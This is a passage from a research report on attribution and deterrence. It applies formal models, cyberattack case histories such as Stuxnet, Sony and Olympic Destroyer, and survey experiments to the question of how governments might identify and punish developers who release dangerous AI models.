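The best policy punishes more after only some kinds of evidence. In another example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack in half of the rounds. Strong evidence appears after 1/2 of its attacks and in 1/6 of the rounds without an attack, while ambiguous evidence appears in 1/3 of the rounds whether or not it attacks. The attacker's gain is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1, and the defender's benefit from punishing is equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/5.

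Without commitment, the defender punishes half the time after either kind of evidence, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With commitment, the defender punishes 3/4 of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence, and the attacker uses only half of its opportunities. (The paper's figure of 1/4 is the share of all rounds, including those without an opportunity.) If the defender loses 1 from being attacked, its expected loss falls from about 0.43 to 0.26 with commitment, although it sometimes has to carry out punishments it would rather avoid.

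Ambiguous evidence is no more likely after an attack than without one, so punishing a suspect because of it does not deter attacks. The defender used to punish on such evidence only because attacks were so common that the suspect was guilty half the time. With fewer attacks, the suspect is guilty only a quarter of the time.

In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky use an invented crisis to illustrate the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence. Iranian operatives steal plans for an American fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses its military networks, China attacks the power grid around Washington, and an American missile kills two dozen Chinese programmers. The model leaves out this kind of escalation because its attackers cannot hit back. In the 2020 paper,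 Baliga and colleagues add that misidentification might sometimes prevent escalation, since a country that cannot tell who attacked it may not retaliate.

Edwards and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because an attack's location is weak evidence of who is behind it. A rule that punished a base developer for every dangerous derivative of its weights might have the same weakness. Edwards and colleagues describe a case in which indirect responsibility seems to have worked. In 2008, Israel said it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for rockets that a smaller group had fired, and by their account Hamas has usually restrained that group. Hamas had some control over the people firing the rockets. This suggests that such a rule would suit a compute provider,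 which can cut off a customer, better than a developer that has already published its weights.

Commitment can also mean giving up a milder penalty. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a harsher penalty always strengthens deterrence, but a milder alternative can weaken it because the defender may choose it when in doubt. Suppose the government facing three equally active laboratories can already revoke a laboratory's licence, the penalty assumed so far, and now gains the option of a fine. The fine hurts the laboratory 0.3 times as much, gives the government a benefit of 0.35 instead of 0.5, and causes the government a loss of 0.5 instead of 1 if the laboratory is innocent. When the government is 60% sure, its expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 from revoking the licence and 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.15 from a fine, so it chooses the fine. Each laboratory's expected penalty drops from 0.6 to 0.18,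 and the laboratories release dangerous models in 76% of their opportunities instead of 20%. The government would have done better to rule out fines in advance.

### Threatening the most deterrable actor

A government that commits itself in advance also has to decide which developers to threaten most heavily. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the value of a tougher threat against an attacker depends on how many of its attacks are only just worthwhile to it, how much more likely the evidence is if that attacker is responsible, and how much its attacks harm the defender. The value depends little on how aggressive the attacker is overall.

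In the example with an aggressive C, A's gains are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and C's from 0 to 1.5. Raising the expected penalty by 0.1 prevents releases in about 13% of A's opportunities but only 7% of C's. If the evidence is equally good against both and their releases do equal harm, a tougher threat against A prevents twice as much harm as the same change against C. It may also help deter C, which would have less cover if A released less often.

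This suggests that a government watching AI developers should concentrate on those whose models it can recognise and who have much to lose under its jurisdiction, such as contracts or access to chips. An anonymous fine-tuner is a poor target by both standards. These priorities could change if developers who are harder to deter released far more dangerous models.

### Framing a rival

A developer whose work is easy to recognise is easier to deter, but imitating that work also gives others a better disguise. Baliga and colleagues extend their model by letting one attacker, the mimic, imitate another's traces to reduce its own chance of punishment. Other things being equal, the mimic more often imitates attackers that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy.

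Suppose laboratories M and A each release dangerous models in 20% of their opportunities, and laboratory C does so in 60%. Half of M's attempts to imitate another laboratory succeed, and the evidence correctly identifies A and C as the source of their own releases with probability 0.6. Ignoring other errors, if M always imitates A, it is responsible for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.12), or 45%, of the evidence against A. If M always imitates C, it is responsible for only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.36), or 22%, of the evidence against C. If the evidence identified C with probability 0.9, M's share would be 16%, because more of the evidence against C would come from C's own releases.

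M still has to vary its disguise, because if the government expected it always to imitate C, M could escape suspicion by imitating A. The extension allows only one mimic. If there were several, each would want to imitate whichever attacker the others were imitating, so different attackers could end up as the usual target.

The developer of a popular open-weight model would be an attractive target by these criteria, because the model's weights are easy to copy and identify. A government that develops a better test for one laboratory's models may also make it more tempting for others to pose as that laboratory. Both points are inferences, and they hold only to the extent that the government treats evidence about the weights as evidence about who released the model.

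In Baliga and colleagues' extension, the mimic wants only to hide and gains nothing if the government punishes its target. AI developers compete, so one might frame a rival to make it lose customers or chips. That developer would have to convince the government that the rival was responsible, whereas inconclusive evidence can be enough for a developer that only wants to hide. A developer trying to harm a rival would probably choose one that the government already distrusted and whose punishment would bring it the most business.

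### Claiming to have been framed

Baliga and colleagues note that a guilty state can also avoid blame by pretending that another actor mimicked it, although they do not model this. They quote P. W. Singer and Allan Friedman, who observe that outsiders have an incentive to attack through Chinese computers because suspicion will fall on China, and that this incentive helps Chinese attackers deny responsibility.

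Such an excuse could protect C from punishment in the example with M. When M always imitates C, C is responsible for 78% of the evidence against it. A government that needed to be 80% sure would not punish C, although it would have done so if M had not existed. C does not have to show that M was responsible, or even know that M exists. Its excuse becomes stronger as others imitate it more often.

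The government learns nothing from C's denial alone, because a guilty laboratory would deny responsibility as readily as an innocent one. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a defender can sometimes gain by asking an attacker for messages that affect how likely the defender is to punish others. But competing laboratories would have reason to accuse each other. The government might learn more by asking for something a guilty laboratory could not supply, such as complete training records. If innocent laboratories could hand these over easily, a refusal would be evidence of guilt.

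The accuser may also be dishonest. Edwards and colleagues do not model a victim blaming someone it knows to be innocent. A government that wanted to hold back a foreign developer could falsely blame it for an anonymous release, so some developers who say they were framed might be right even if no rival planted evidence.

### Threats that nobody can verify

Governments also make claims that others cannot check. The Stimson Center recommends that states improve their signalling to deter cyberattacks, but the model by Welburn and colleagues (2022) suggests that signalling has limits. In the model, a single attacker does not know how strongly the defender can retaliate. The defender cannot prove its strength, because demonstrating a cyber weapon reveals the software flaw it exploits, which makes the weapon useless.

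In the 2019 version, Welburn and colleagues prove that the defender cannot always be honest in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every claim of strength, a weak defender would make the same claim. Claims can still convey some information. In one equilibrium, a strong defender always claims to be strong, and a weak one sometimes does. A defender that claims strength then retaliates regardless of the evidence. The attacker attacks more often after this claim than after an admission of weakness, because holding back would not prevent retaliation. The defender can still benefit, because more of the attacks come when it is best able to respond.

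A government that claims it can trace any AI model would face a similar problem if proving the claim meant showing fine-tuners how to defeat the test. Laboratories would probably discount the claim. This inference is looser than the others, because the formal model is about the strength of retaliation and includes no other actor who could be blamed.

### When to accuse anyone

Even a government that knows who is responsible may do better to say nothing. In the model by Edwards and colleagues, the best choice for the victim of an attack depends on whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. The victim gains *g* by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses *C* by blaming an invulnerable one, and loses *n* to public criticism by staying silent. If it cannot tell which kind of attacker it faces, it should assign blame when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds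 (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*). With *C* at 4, *g* at 2 and *n* at 1, the threshold is 50%. If public anger raises *n* to 2.5, the threshold falls to 25%. By inference, an outcry over a dangerous model could push a government into accusing a laboratory even if the evidence had not improved.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. Nothing in their model deters an invulnerable attacker, and a victim that is already confident enough to assign blame deters no more attacks by becoming surer. But their conditions include an exception when a vulnerable attacker faces a victim that is not confident. This attacker holds back if the probability that the victim knows enough to blame it exceeds the attacker's gain divided by its loss from blame. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 10, that probability must exceed 30%. The victim could therefore deter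 this attacker by visibly improving its attribution.

They also find that unequal attribution abilities are dangerous when either side can attack. A country that cannot identify its attackers is likely to become a victim, and may decide that it has little to lose by attacking first. A third party can also break a peace between two countries if one wrongly blames the other, which then attacks in response. For two governments watching each other's AI developers, this suggests that sharing provenance tests could make both safer, because an unsigned model from a third country would be less likely to set them against each other. But each would also show the other's developers what its tests detect, and so how to evade them.

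## The historical record of attributing cyberattacks

The formal models reduce a government's evidence to a few probabilities. The history of cyberattacks gives some idea of where real evidence comes from, how long it takes to collect and what governments do with it. In five well-known cases, most investigators now agree on who was responsible. These cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody can list the attacks that victims never noticed or never solved.

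| Case | First suspect | Later finding | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise (1998) | Iraq | Two Californian boys and an Israeli teenager | About three weeks | Guilty pleas, and eight months in prison for the Israeli |
| Stuxnet (discovered in 2010) | Nobody, because Iran did not recognise the attack | The United States and Israel, which have never officially confirmed it | More than four years until discovery, and about two more until detailed press reports | None announced |
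| Sony Pictures (2014) | North Korea, or a former employee | North Korea | Under four weeks | American sanctions in 2015, and charges against a programmer in 2018 |
| Winter Olympics (2018) | North Korea, judging by the code | Russian military intelligence | Two weeks until a press leak, and 32 months until formal charges | Charges against six officers |
| Use of Iranian hacking tools (2017–2019) | Iran, judging by the tools | Turla, a group with reported links to Russian intelligence | About two years from the first British warning to a full account | None announced |

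### The evidence in the five cases

In February 1998, intruders used only moderately sophisticated tools to get into more than 500 military, commercial and university computer systems, according to The IT Law Wiki. At the time, the United States was preparing for possible military operations in the Gulf. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a message to field offices, noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns. The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* listed Saddam Hussein, Hamas, North Korea, a Colombian drug cartel and mischievous teenagers as possible culprits.

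Iraq was never more than a suspect. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, John Hamre, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalls that after about a week officials believed it was "probably hackers", but that an overseas connection left them unsure. A court-ordered wiretap helped to resolve the uncertainty. FBI records at the National Security Archive show that agents searched two homes in California on 25 February, and that both boys confessed and gave information about the Israeli. Officials had suspected Iraq largely because it had a motive. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that motives are so common in cyberspace that reasoning from them can lead a government to punish the innocent.

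Stuxnet went unrecognised for years because it wore out Iran's centrifuges gradually. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, date its earliest known version to November 2005. Iran could not punish anyone for an attack it had not detected. But once analysts had the code, its sophistication narrowed the list of suspects. It exploited four or five previously unreported software flaws. Its developers also knew the exact specifications of the centrifuges at Natanz and would have needed some of the same machines for testing. Rid and Buchanan conclude that probably no private group, and few governments, could have tested such a weapon. The case against the United States and Israel rests on clues like these and on what unnamed officials told journalists.

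In the Sony case, the first suspicion, that North Korea was responsible, was right. Hackers wiped the film studio's computers and leaked its files in November 2014, shortly before it was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. Edwards and colleagues note that outside experts were sceptical until the FBI supplied more evidence. In January, the FBI's director said the hackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Koreans used. The new evidence made others more willing to accept the government's conclusion, which had not changed.

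The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea was a false flag. Malicious software disrupted computer networks during the opening ceremony on 9 February, and parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. According to NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), North Korea was an attractive country to frame because the Sony hack had already made it highly suspect. Researchers at the Russian security firm Kaspersky then found that the attackers had copied a hidden record from North Korean malware into their own program. Such a record shows which software was used to build a program, and this one did not match the program it was attached to. By 24 February, American officials were telling The Washington Post that Russian military spies were responsible, but the United States did not bring charges until October 2020.

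In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla had taken over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers. A victim that recognised these genuine Iranian tools might well have blamed Iran. British investigators had reported Turla's use of the tools in 2017, but learned only later that the tools were Iranian. In some intrusions, a computer associated with the Iranians installed the tool, and a computer associated with Turla connected to it afterwards. Turla may have wanted the Iranians' access to victims more than a disguise.

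### Attribution as a graded judgement

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a judgement that investigators build up on three levels, with varying confidence, rather than a problem they either solve or fail to solve. At the technical level, analysts study the intruders' code, servers and mistakes to learn how the attack worked. At the operational level, they combine these clues with other intelligence to establish what kind of operation it was and what preparation it required. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and consider how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, since investigators may learn from log files exactly how an intruder got in but can rarely tell from them what the intruder wanted.

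Many technical clues are also easy to fake. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers who had set their software to check for instructions only during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. Another group's spying software contained Spanish slang that, according to the researchers who found it, a foreigner would be unlikely to use. A careful impostor could fake either clue. Rid and Buchanan still consider such clues worth collecting because they can strengthen a hypothesis that other evidence supports. They found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from intruders who made mistakes or did not think about the traces their methods would leave.

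The best evidence may come from outside the victim's network. In 1998, the same year as Solar Sunrise, American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked past aerial and satellite images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. This wider range of evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan argue that access to such sources gives states with capable intelligence agencies an advantage over even the best private firms.

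The quality of an attribution also depends on the investigators' skill, the time available and how careful the intruder was. Governments devote more skill and time to a case when the damage is greater, which is why Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". The chance of correct attribution, *p* in the earlier formula, is therefore partly a government's own choice. Governments may still make political decisions before the investigation is finished. Prejudice can also distort the result. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

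### Large attacks and small ones

If governments try harder to identify the attacker after a serious attack, the threat of punishment should be a stronger deterrent to such attacks. Jon Lindsay argues this with a formal model in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), which sets out to explain why anonymous attacks on minor targets are common and those on valuable targets are rare. An attack on a valuable target usually needs more reconnaissance, people and time, all of which create opportunities for mistakes. The victim is also more willing to pay for an investigation and to accept the risks of retaliating. A government whose power grid has failed will probably spend millions of dollars to find the attacker, while a company that has lost $50,000 will not.

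Lindsay concludes that deterrence tends to work for the most valuable targets and usually fails for the rest. On this view, frequent minor intrusions are weak evidence about whether threats prevent disasters. The historical cases support the claim that serious attacks can be traced better than the claim that the risk of being traced deters them. Stuxnet's complexity reduced the number of suspects, and American officials identified those behind the Sony and Olympic attacks within weeks, but the prospect of exposure did not stop any of these attacks. Worse attacks may be rare because governments fear retaliation, or because such attacks are difficult and few governments have had reason to attempt them.

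Sceptics doubt that identifying the culprit is enough. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, points out that cyberattacks take effect indirectly and that a single operation may have several stages and purposes. A government that knows who broke in may still need to find out what they intended, and the extra time and uncertainty discourage it from relying on punishment. In a supporting example from Rid and Buchanan, a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much worse, or an accident during reconnaissance, and each would call for a different response.

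OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) finds little evidence that coalitions of accusing states have been effective, and considers sanctions of limited value in deterring hackers. This is a trade publication's judgement, and nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without sanctions. Still, of the five cases in the table, only the one with the least powerful culprits led to a prison sentence.

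Besides denial, Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* identifies two ways of preventing attacks that the attribution problem does not strongly hinder: economic ties that make an attack harm the attacker too, and taboos against certain kinds of attack. Economic ties can restrain an attacker that expects to stay anonymous, because damage to a trading partner hurts the attacker whether or not it is identified. A taboo seems to depend more on attribution if states respect it only because they fear public disgrace.

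### Knowing, proving and acting

A government may be sure who attacked it without having public proof, and it may impose no penalty even when it has proof. Repussard argues in *There Is No Attribution Problem, Only a Diplomatic One* that technical evidence and intelligence now allow high-confidence attribution, so the remaining difficulty is diplomatic.

Invented numbers show how much this matters for deterrence. Suppose investigators identify the culprit in 80% of cases, the government is willing to publish enough proof in half of those, and it imposes a penalty in half of the cases it has proved. The attacker then faces a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% chance of punishment. Perfect investigators would raise this to only 25%, whereas a government that always acted on its published findings would raise it to 40%. (The calculation ignores secret retaliation, which does not require public proof.)

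Governments often hold back evidence to protect their sources and methods. In October 2012, the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a recent attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran's cyber activities a few paragraphs later. Newspapers took this as an accusation, but Panetta gave no evidence of a link. When prosecutors charged the five Chinese officers in 2014, they were more specific, naming six victims and describing what the hackers stole and when, but they revealed little of the evidence that connected the officers to the thefts.

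Rid and Buchanan want governments to publish more. Detailed evidence makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts improve the analysis and helps other organisations defend themselves. They also recommend stating how probable a conclusion is. But attackers also learn what to avoid from published findings, as they do from published provenance tests.

Some victims never accuse anyone. War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016) points out that a victim may have reasons to keep a culprit's identity secret, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the victim doesn't know who attacked it or is only pretending not to. Governments may therefore be better at identifying attackers than the public record suggests. Other would-be attackers also cannot learn from cases that a victim settles quietly.

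Governments may name an attacker for reasons other than punishment. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, trace the practice partly to governments' wish to influence what states consider acceptable, after few other measures had worked. In February 2018, for instance, the United States, Britain, Denmark and several other countries blamed Russia within days of each other for NotPetya, malware that had caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide the previous year. An accusation is harder to dismiss when several countries make it, although they may all be relying on the same intelligence.

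International agreement on rules has not removed the problem. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* notes that all UN members endorsed a framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace in 2021. States had continued to ignore the rules, so discussion moved to how to hold them accountable. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, Hurel and Mott recommend responding faster to intrusions that fall short of an armed attack, using economic, diplomatic or covert measures proportionate to the harm. But a faster response leaves less time to investigate, so it could increase the risk of blaming the wrong actor.

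### Security firms and independent investigators

Private companies have published much of the most detailed evidence against hackers. In February 2013, the American firm Mandiant identified a Chinese military unit as the source of a long series of intrusions, 15 months before the United States charged five of the unit's officers. Mandiant's report contained more technical detail than the charges. Another firm, CrowdStrike, traced a hacker from an online nickname to a real name and then to a photo album. Details in the pictures led the firm to a military headquarters in Shanghai.

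Publicity can disrupt hackers' operations even if no government punishes them. Rid and Buchanan report that the activity Mandiant had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until nearly 160 days after publication. Two other operations disappeared after Kaspersky exposed them, although it had not named a suspect or even a country. These hackers presumably abandoned their servers because defenders could now recognise them, so exposure worked more by making attacks harder than by punishing the attackers. The effect doesn't always last. Another group that Kaspersky exposed moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

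Security firms do not have to protect state secrets, but they have their own interests. They sell protection against the groups they expose, compete to publish striking findings, and may hesitate to accuse their own government or a large customer. They also disagree about methods. Rid and Buchanan found that Kaspersky and another large firm, FireEye, were more sceptical than some competitors about tracing individual hackers. Firms that accuse attackers can also become targets. Mandiant's websites came under prolonged attack from China in the month after its report.

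Some proposals would assign attribution to a body that is neither a government nor a security company. In 2017, Microsoft called for an independent organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks by states and publish its evidence. That same year, *Stateless Attribution*, by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, proposed a global consortium of technical experts, academics and lawyers, without government members. Neither proposal has produced a body with recognised authority to name culprits.

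The main difficulty is giving a consortium both independence and access to evidence. One without governments would be harder to dismiss as partisan, but it would lack the intercepts and human sources that were very useful in Moonlight Maze. If governments supplied that evidence, they could choose what the consortium saw. A similar body for AI might depend less on secret intelligence, because experts from several countries could repeat a provenance test on a public model. It would still need account and payment records to find out who uploaded the model, and only companies or courts could supply those.

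### How far the lessons apply to AI

Few organisations could carry out a large training project, just as few could have built Stuxnet. Training requires scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so an intelligence agency that learned of a secret project would start with a short list of suspects. Chip purchases, construction work and power demand also leave evidence outside the developer's computers. Lindsay's reasoning applies too, because a larger project involves more employees and suppliers who might reveal something, and gives a rival government more reason to investigate. The list of suspects will grow if training becomes cheaper, and DeepSeek's R1 has shown that outsiders can overestimate the hardware needed for a good model.

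Cyber investigators usually start with a damaged or suspicious network and work backwards. But a hidden training project, even a large one, has no victim to report it, so the main danger is a detection failure like Iran's.

Lindsay's argument applies poorly to copied weights and cheap fine-tuning. In his model, attackers generally have to do more work to hit a more valuable target, and that work leaves more evidence. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model benefits from a training run that another organisation paid for, so the result could be very dangerous even if the fine-tuning took only a few days on rented chips. A government would have good reason to investigate but might find little evidence. Stolen weights are an intermediate case. Breaking into a well-guarded company is itself a cyberattack and may leave the usual traces, but the people who later pass the file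 around need not leave any on the company's network.

The closest precedent for a dangerous derivative model is Turla's use of Iranian tools. Recognising the tools showed who had made them, but investigators needed evidence from the servers to work out who was using them. Similarly, a provenance test can identify a model's base developer but not who fine-tuned it. Turla had to break into the Iranians' systems, whereas downloading an open-weight model involves no break-in that investigators could trace.

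Cyber investigators also benefit from repetition. Hacking groups reuse code and servers, so analysts can link their attacks and wait for somebody to make a mistake. A person who uploads a single model from a new account may not give investigators another chance to identify them. Late attribution is also less useful after a model release, because charges filed 32 months later might still deter others but would not remove the copies people have already made.

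### Whether AI makes attribution harder

In 2014, before AI played much part in hacking, Rid and Buchanan expected better detection systems to make attribution easier, but expected encryption and the lessons attackers learn from published cases to make it harder. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about AI and cyber conflict as a whole. It reviews the literature, lists 44 ways AI might affect the contest between attackers and defenders, and describes its assessments of the individual arguments as preliminary and uncertain.

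Rid and Buchanan describe clues such as working hours, lunch breaks and language. These would be weaker evidence of where an operator lives if an AI agent did the hacking, because an agent needs no breaks and can write in almost any language. Agents might also make fewer of the careless errors that have exposed human hackers, though they could make new kinds. Some evidence would survive, because an operator still has to choose targets, pay for computing power and do something with what the agent steals. If a company runs the agent's model, its account logs may also help. These are inferences from older cases, and they apply less to an agent that chooses its own targets.

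AI could also make it harder to convince the public of who was responsible for an attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the possibility that AI-generated disinformation could obscure this, though it gives no example. Such disinformation might not mislead an intelligence agency with good sources of its own, but it could flood the public debate with convincing evidence against several other suspects. A government that needed allies to join it in sanctions might then fail to persuade them, even if its investigators had identified the right culprit.

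## Experiments on retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

The historical cases show how governments responded to attacks, but not how they would have responded if they had been more or less sure of the culprit. Researchers can vary that certainty in survey experiments. They describe an invented attack to hundreds or thousands of people, randomly assign each person a version with different details, and ask how the country should respond. The random assignment lets them attribute a difference in the answers to the detail that changed.

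In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender punishes only when its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds a threshold. Members of the public presumably have different thresholds. Suppose a third of them need to be 40% sure before they support retaliation, a third 60% and a third 90%. Support would then be 33% when the government is 50% sure, and 67% whether the government is 70% or 85% sure. More certainty increases support only if it passes some people's thresholds.

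### How much certainty matters

Most of the experiments find that doubt reduces support for retaliation. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much harm it did, how certain the attribution was and how long it took. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the harm. Uncertain attribution and late discovery lowered it, and these two factors mattered more than the type of attack or the damage. They lowered support after physical attacks too, so the effect was not just leniency about hacking.

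Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between two scenarios at a time. In a typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources are 70% certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that Britain did in the other. The scenarios also differed in the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. Across these choices, respondents supported retaliation less when certainty was lower.

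Doubt about who attacked may also change which kind of retaliation people prefer. In a similar experiment, Jardine and Porter's *Pick Your Poison* found that such doubt reduced support for the more severe options. They conclude that uncertain attribution hampers deterrence but helps to limit escalation. The respondents acted like the government in the earlier example, which settles for a fine because it is only 60% sure of a laboratory's guilt.

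Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found by contrast that the stated certainty about the attacker made no appreciable difference to support for sanctions, a cyberattack in return or airstrikes. They recruited 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described a cyberattack on American banks or nuclear power plants. Some respondents read that Russia was "probably" involved, others that it "almost certainly" was.

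Intelligence agencies use "probably" for a likelihood of 55–80% and "almost certainly" for 95–99%, but respondents may not have noticed the distinction. Kreps and Das also suggest that the scenario's information about whether the assessment had bipartisan support may have diluted the effect. The result doesn't refute the idea of a threshold, because few respondents may have had one between the two levels. Kreps and Das contrast their finding with a 2016 study of national security professionals by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in which changes in probability did matter.

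Agreement between the parties raised support for all three forms of retaliation by about 6 percentage points. A government that wants public backing for sanctions against an AI developer might therefore gain more from persuading the opposition than from slightly improving a good provenance test. This is an inference from a small effect in one experiment.

The harm done had a much larger effect on support for the most violent option. Support for airstrikes was about 32 points higher when the attack killed Americans than when it only cost them money, but deaths had no effect on support for sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) likewise found that Americans favoured retaliation in kind but would escalate as casualties and economic damage rose. The increase wasn't steady, and according to The World's *Ladder Theory Part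 II* (2022), billions of dollars of damage prompted demands as drastic as deaths did.

These results seem to conflict with Hedgecock and Sukin's finding that the scale of an attack hardly matters. The studies may measure different things, since people can agree that an attack deserves some response and still disagree about how harsh it should be. Anger over deaths could lead a government to act on weaker evidence after the most harmful AI releases, when a mistaken response could do the most damage.

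### Usual suspects

Jardine and colleagues found that uncertainty about the attacker reduced support for retaliation more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. Respondents' party loyalties also affected their answers. The researchers conclude that people fall back on their existing political views of a country when the evidence is unclear.

It could be reasonable to punish a rival but not an ally on the same evidence. Suppose someone initially thinks a rival is 50% likely to be responsible for an attack, but would put an ally at only 10%. Evidence that is three times as likely if the suspect is guilty would raise these figures to 75% and 25%. With a threshold of 50%, this person would punish only the rival. But if investigators report that they are 70% sure and have already considered each country's record, adjusting their figure for that record counts it twice. People may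 also have a lower threshold for rivals because they would enjoy seeing them punished. Choices between scenarios alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Under any of them, a public that distrusts a foreign AI developer would probably be more willing to punish it on doubtful evidence, which gives others another reason to frame it.

Leal and Musgrave also found more support for harsh retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals with no such ties. If this holds for AI, an anonymous hobbyist who removed a model's safeguards might provoke less public anger than a state laboratory that did the same.

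Suspects usually deny responsibility. *Denying the Obvious* reports three experiments in which Americans read that a country had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. Some read that the country admitted the attack, and others read that it denied carrying it out. The researchers combined support for condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and war into a score from 0 to 100, then estimated how much of the denial's effect on that score came from doubt about who was responsible.

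| Accused country | Respondents | Evidence against it | Effect of denial on support for escalation | Share of effect due to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 954 | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Nearly 14 points lower | 32% |
| Qatar | 477 | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | About 21 points lower | 60% |
| Iran | 492 | Witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations | Less than 3.5 points lower, short of the usual standard of statistical significance | Not comparable with the others |

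Denial helped Qatar, which has better relations with the United States, more than it helped Iran, and more of Qatar's benefit came from doubt. Stronger evidence removed most of Iran's benefit, which supports Rid and Buchanan's advice that governments should publish more of their evidence. In a separate experiment by Pischedda and Cheon about an explosion at a NATO base, a Russian denial made no significant difference.

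The comparison with an admission probably makes denials look more effective than they are. An admission settles who was responsible, so people who read one have good reason to be surer than people who don't. Anyone who releases a dangerous AI model anonymously is unlikely to admit it, so a government would want to know whether a denial works better than silence, which the experiments did not test.

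Victims may also be too confident. In another experiment, about a terrorist attack that nobody claimed, *Can you have it both ways* found support for the idea that people in the targeted country are more likely than outsiders to be angry, and that anger makes them surer whom to blame even when the evidence is limited. An angry public could therefore pass its threshold for retaliation without new evidence, while allies with the same evidence remained unconvinced.

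### Punishing the proxy instead of the sponsor

Attackers often act through a proxy, such as a militia that a state funds. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) studied responses to direct and proxy attacks among 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, mostly in their last two years of training. The cadets read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that killed or injured four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. In different versions, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor, and it used either a cyberattack or armed force. The cadets chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

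When the Iranian army was responsible, 27% of cadets chose a physical attack on Iran. Only 7% did so when a group sponsored by Iran was responsible, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. Iran therefore gained protection even though the cadets knew it was involved. They could not know how much control Iran had over the group.

The cadets who read about a group with no stated sponsor had to guess whether a state was behind it. Of these 245 cadets, 104 thought no state was involved, while 44 suspected Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia. But 72% preferred to retaliate against the group, and only 8% against the state they suspected.

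This result is consistent with a confidence threshold but doesn't test one cleanly, because the experiment varied how easily a state could deny involvement, not how sure the cadets were of its involvement. Many cadets cited the need for a proportionate response or the risk of a wider war to explain their choices. A few gave reasons closer to doubt. One wrote that the United States knew of Iran's backing but could not necessarily prove it, and would look in the wrong if it attacked Iran.

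The cadets seem to have been willing to escalate after a minor deniable attack while keeping their response limited. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force or if it targeted a proxy's sponsor instead of the proxy. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed one. Part of the difference arises because armed attacks leave less room to escalate. But when an Iranian-sponsored group used a cyberattack, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with the 43% expected if they had chosen at random. When the same group used armed force, 9% escalated, compared with 29% at random.

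In AI, a reseller, a front company or a small fine-tuning firm could act as the proxy. A government that identified such a firm might punish it and leave its undisclosed principal alone, even if it had a good idea who the principal was. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that retaliating against a proxy does little harm to its sponsor and hardly changes the sponsor's incentives. A front company is probably easier to replace than a militia, so punishing one might deter its principal even less.

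### From survey answers to government decisions

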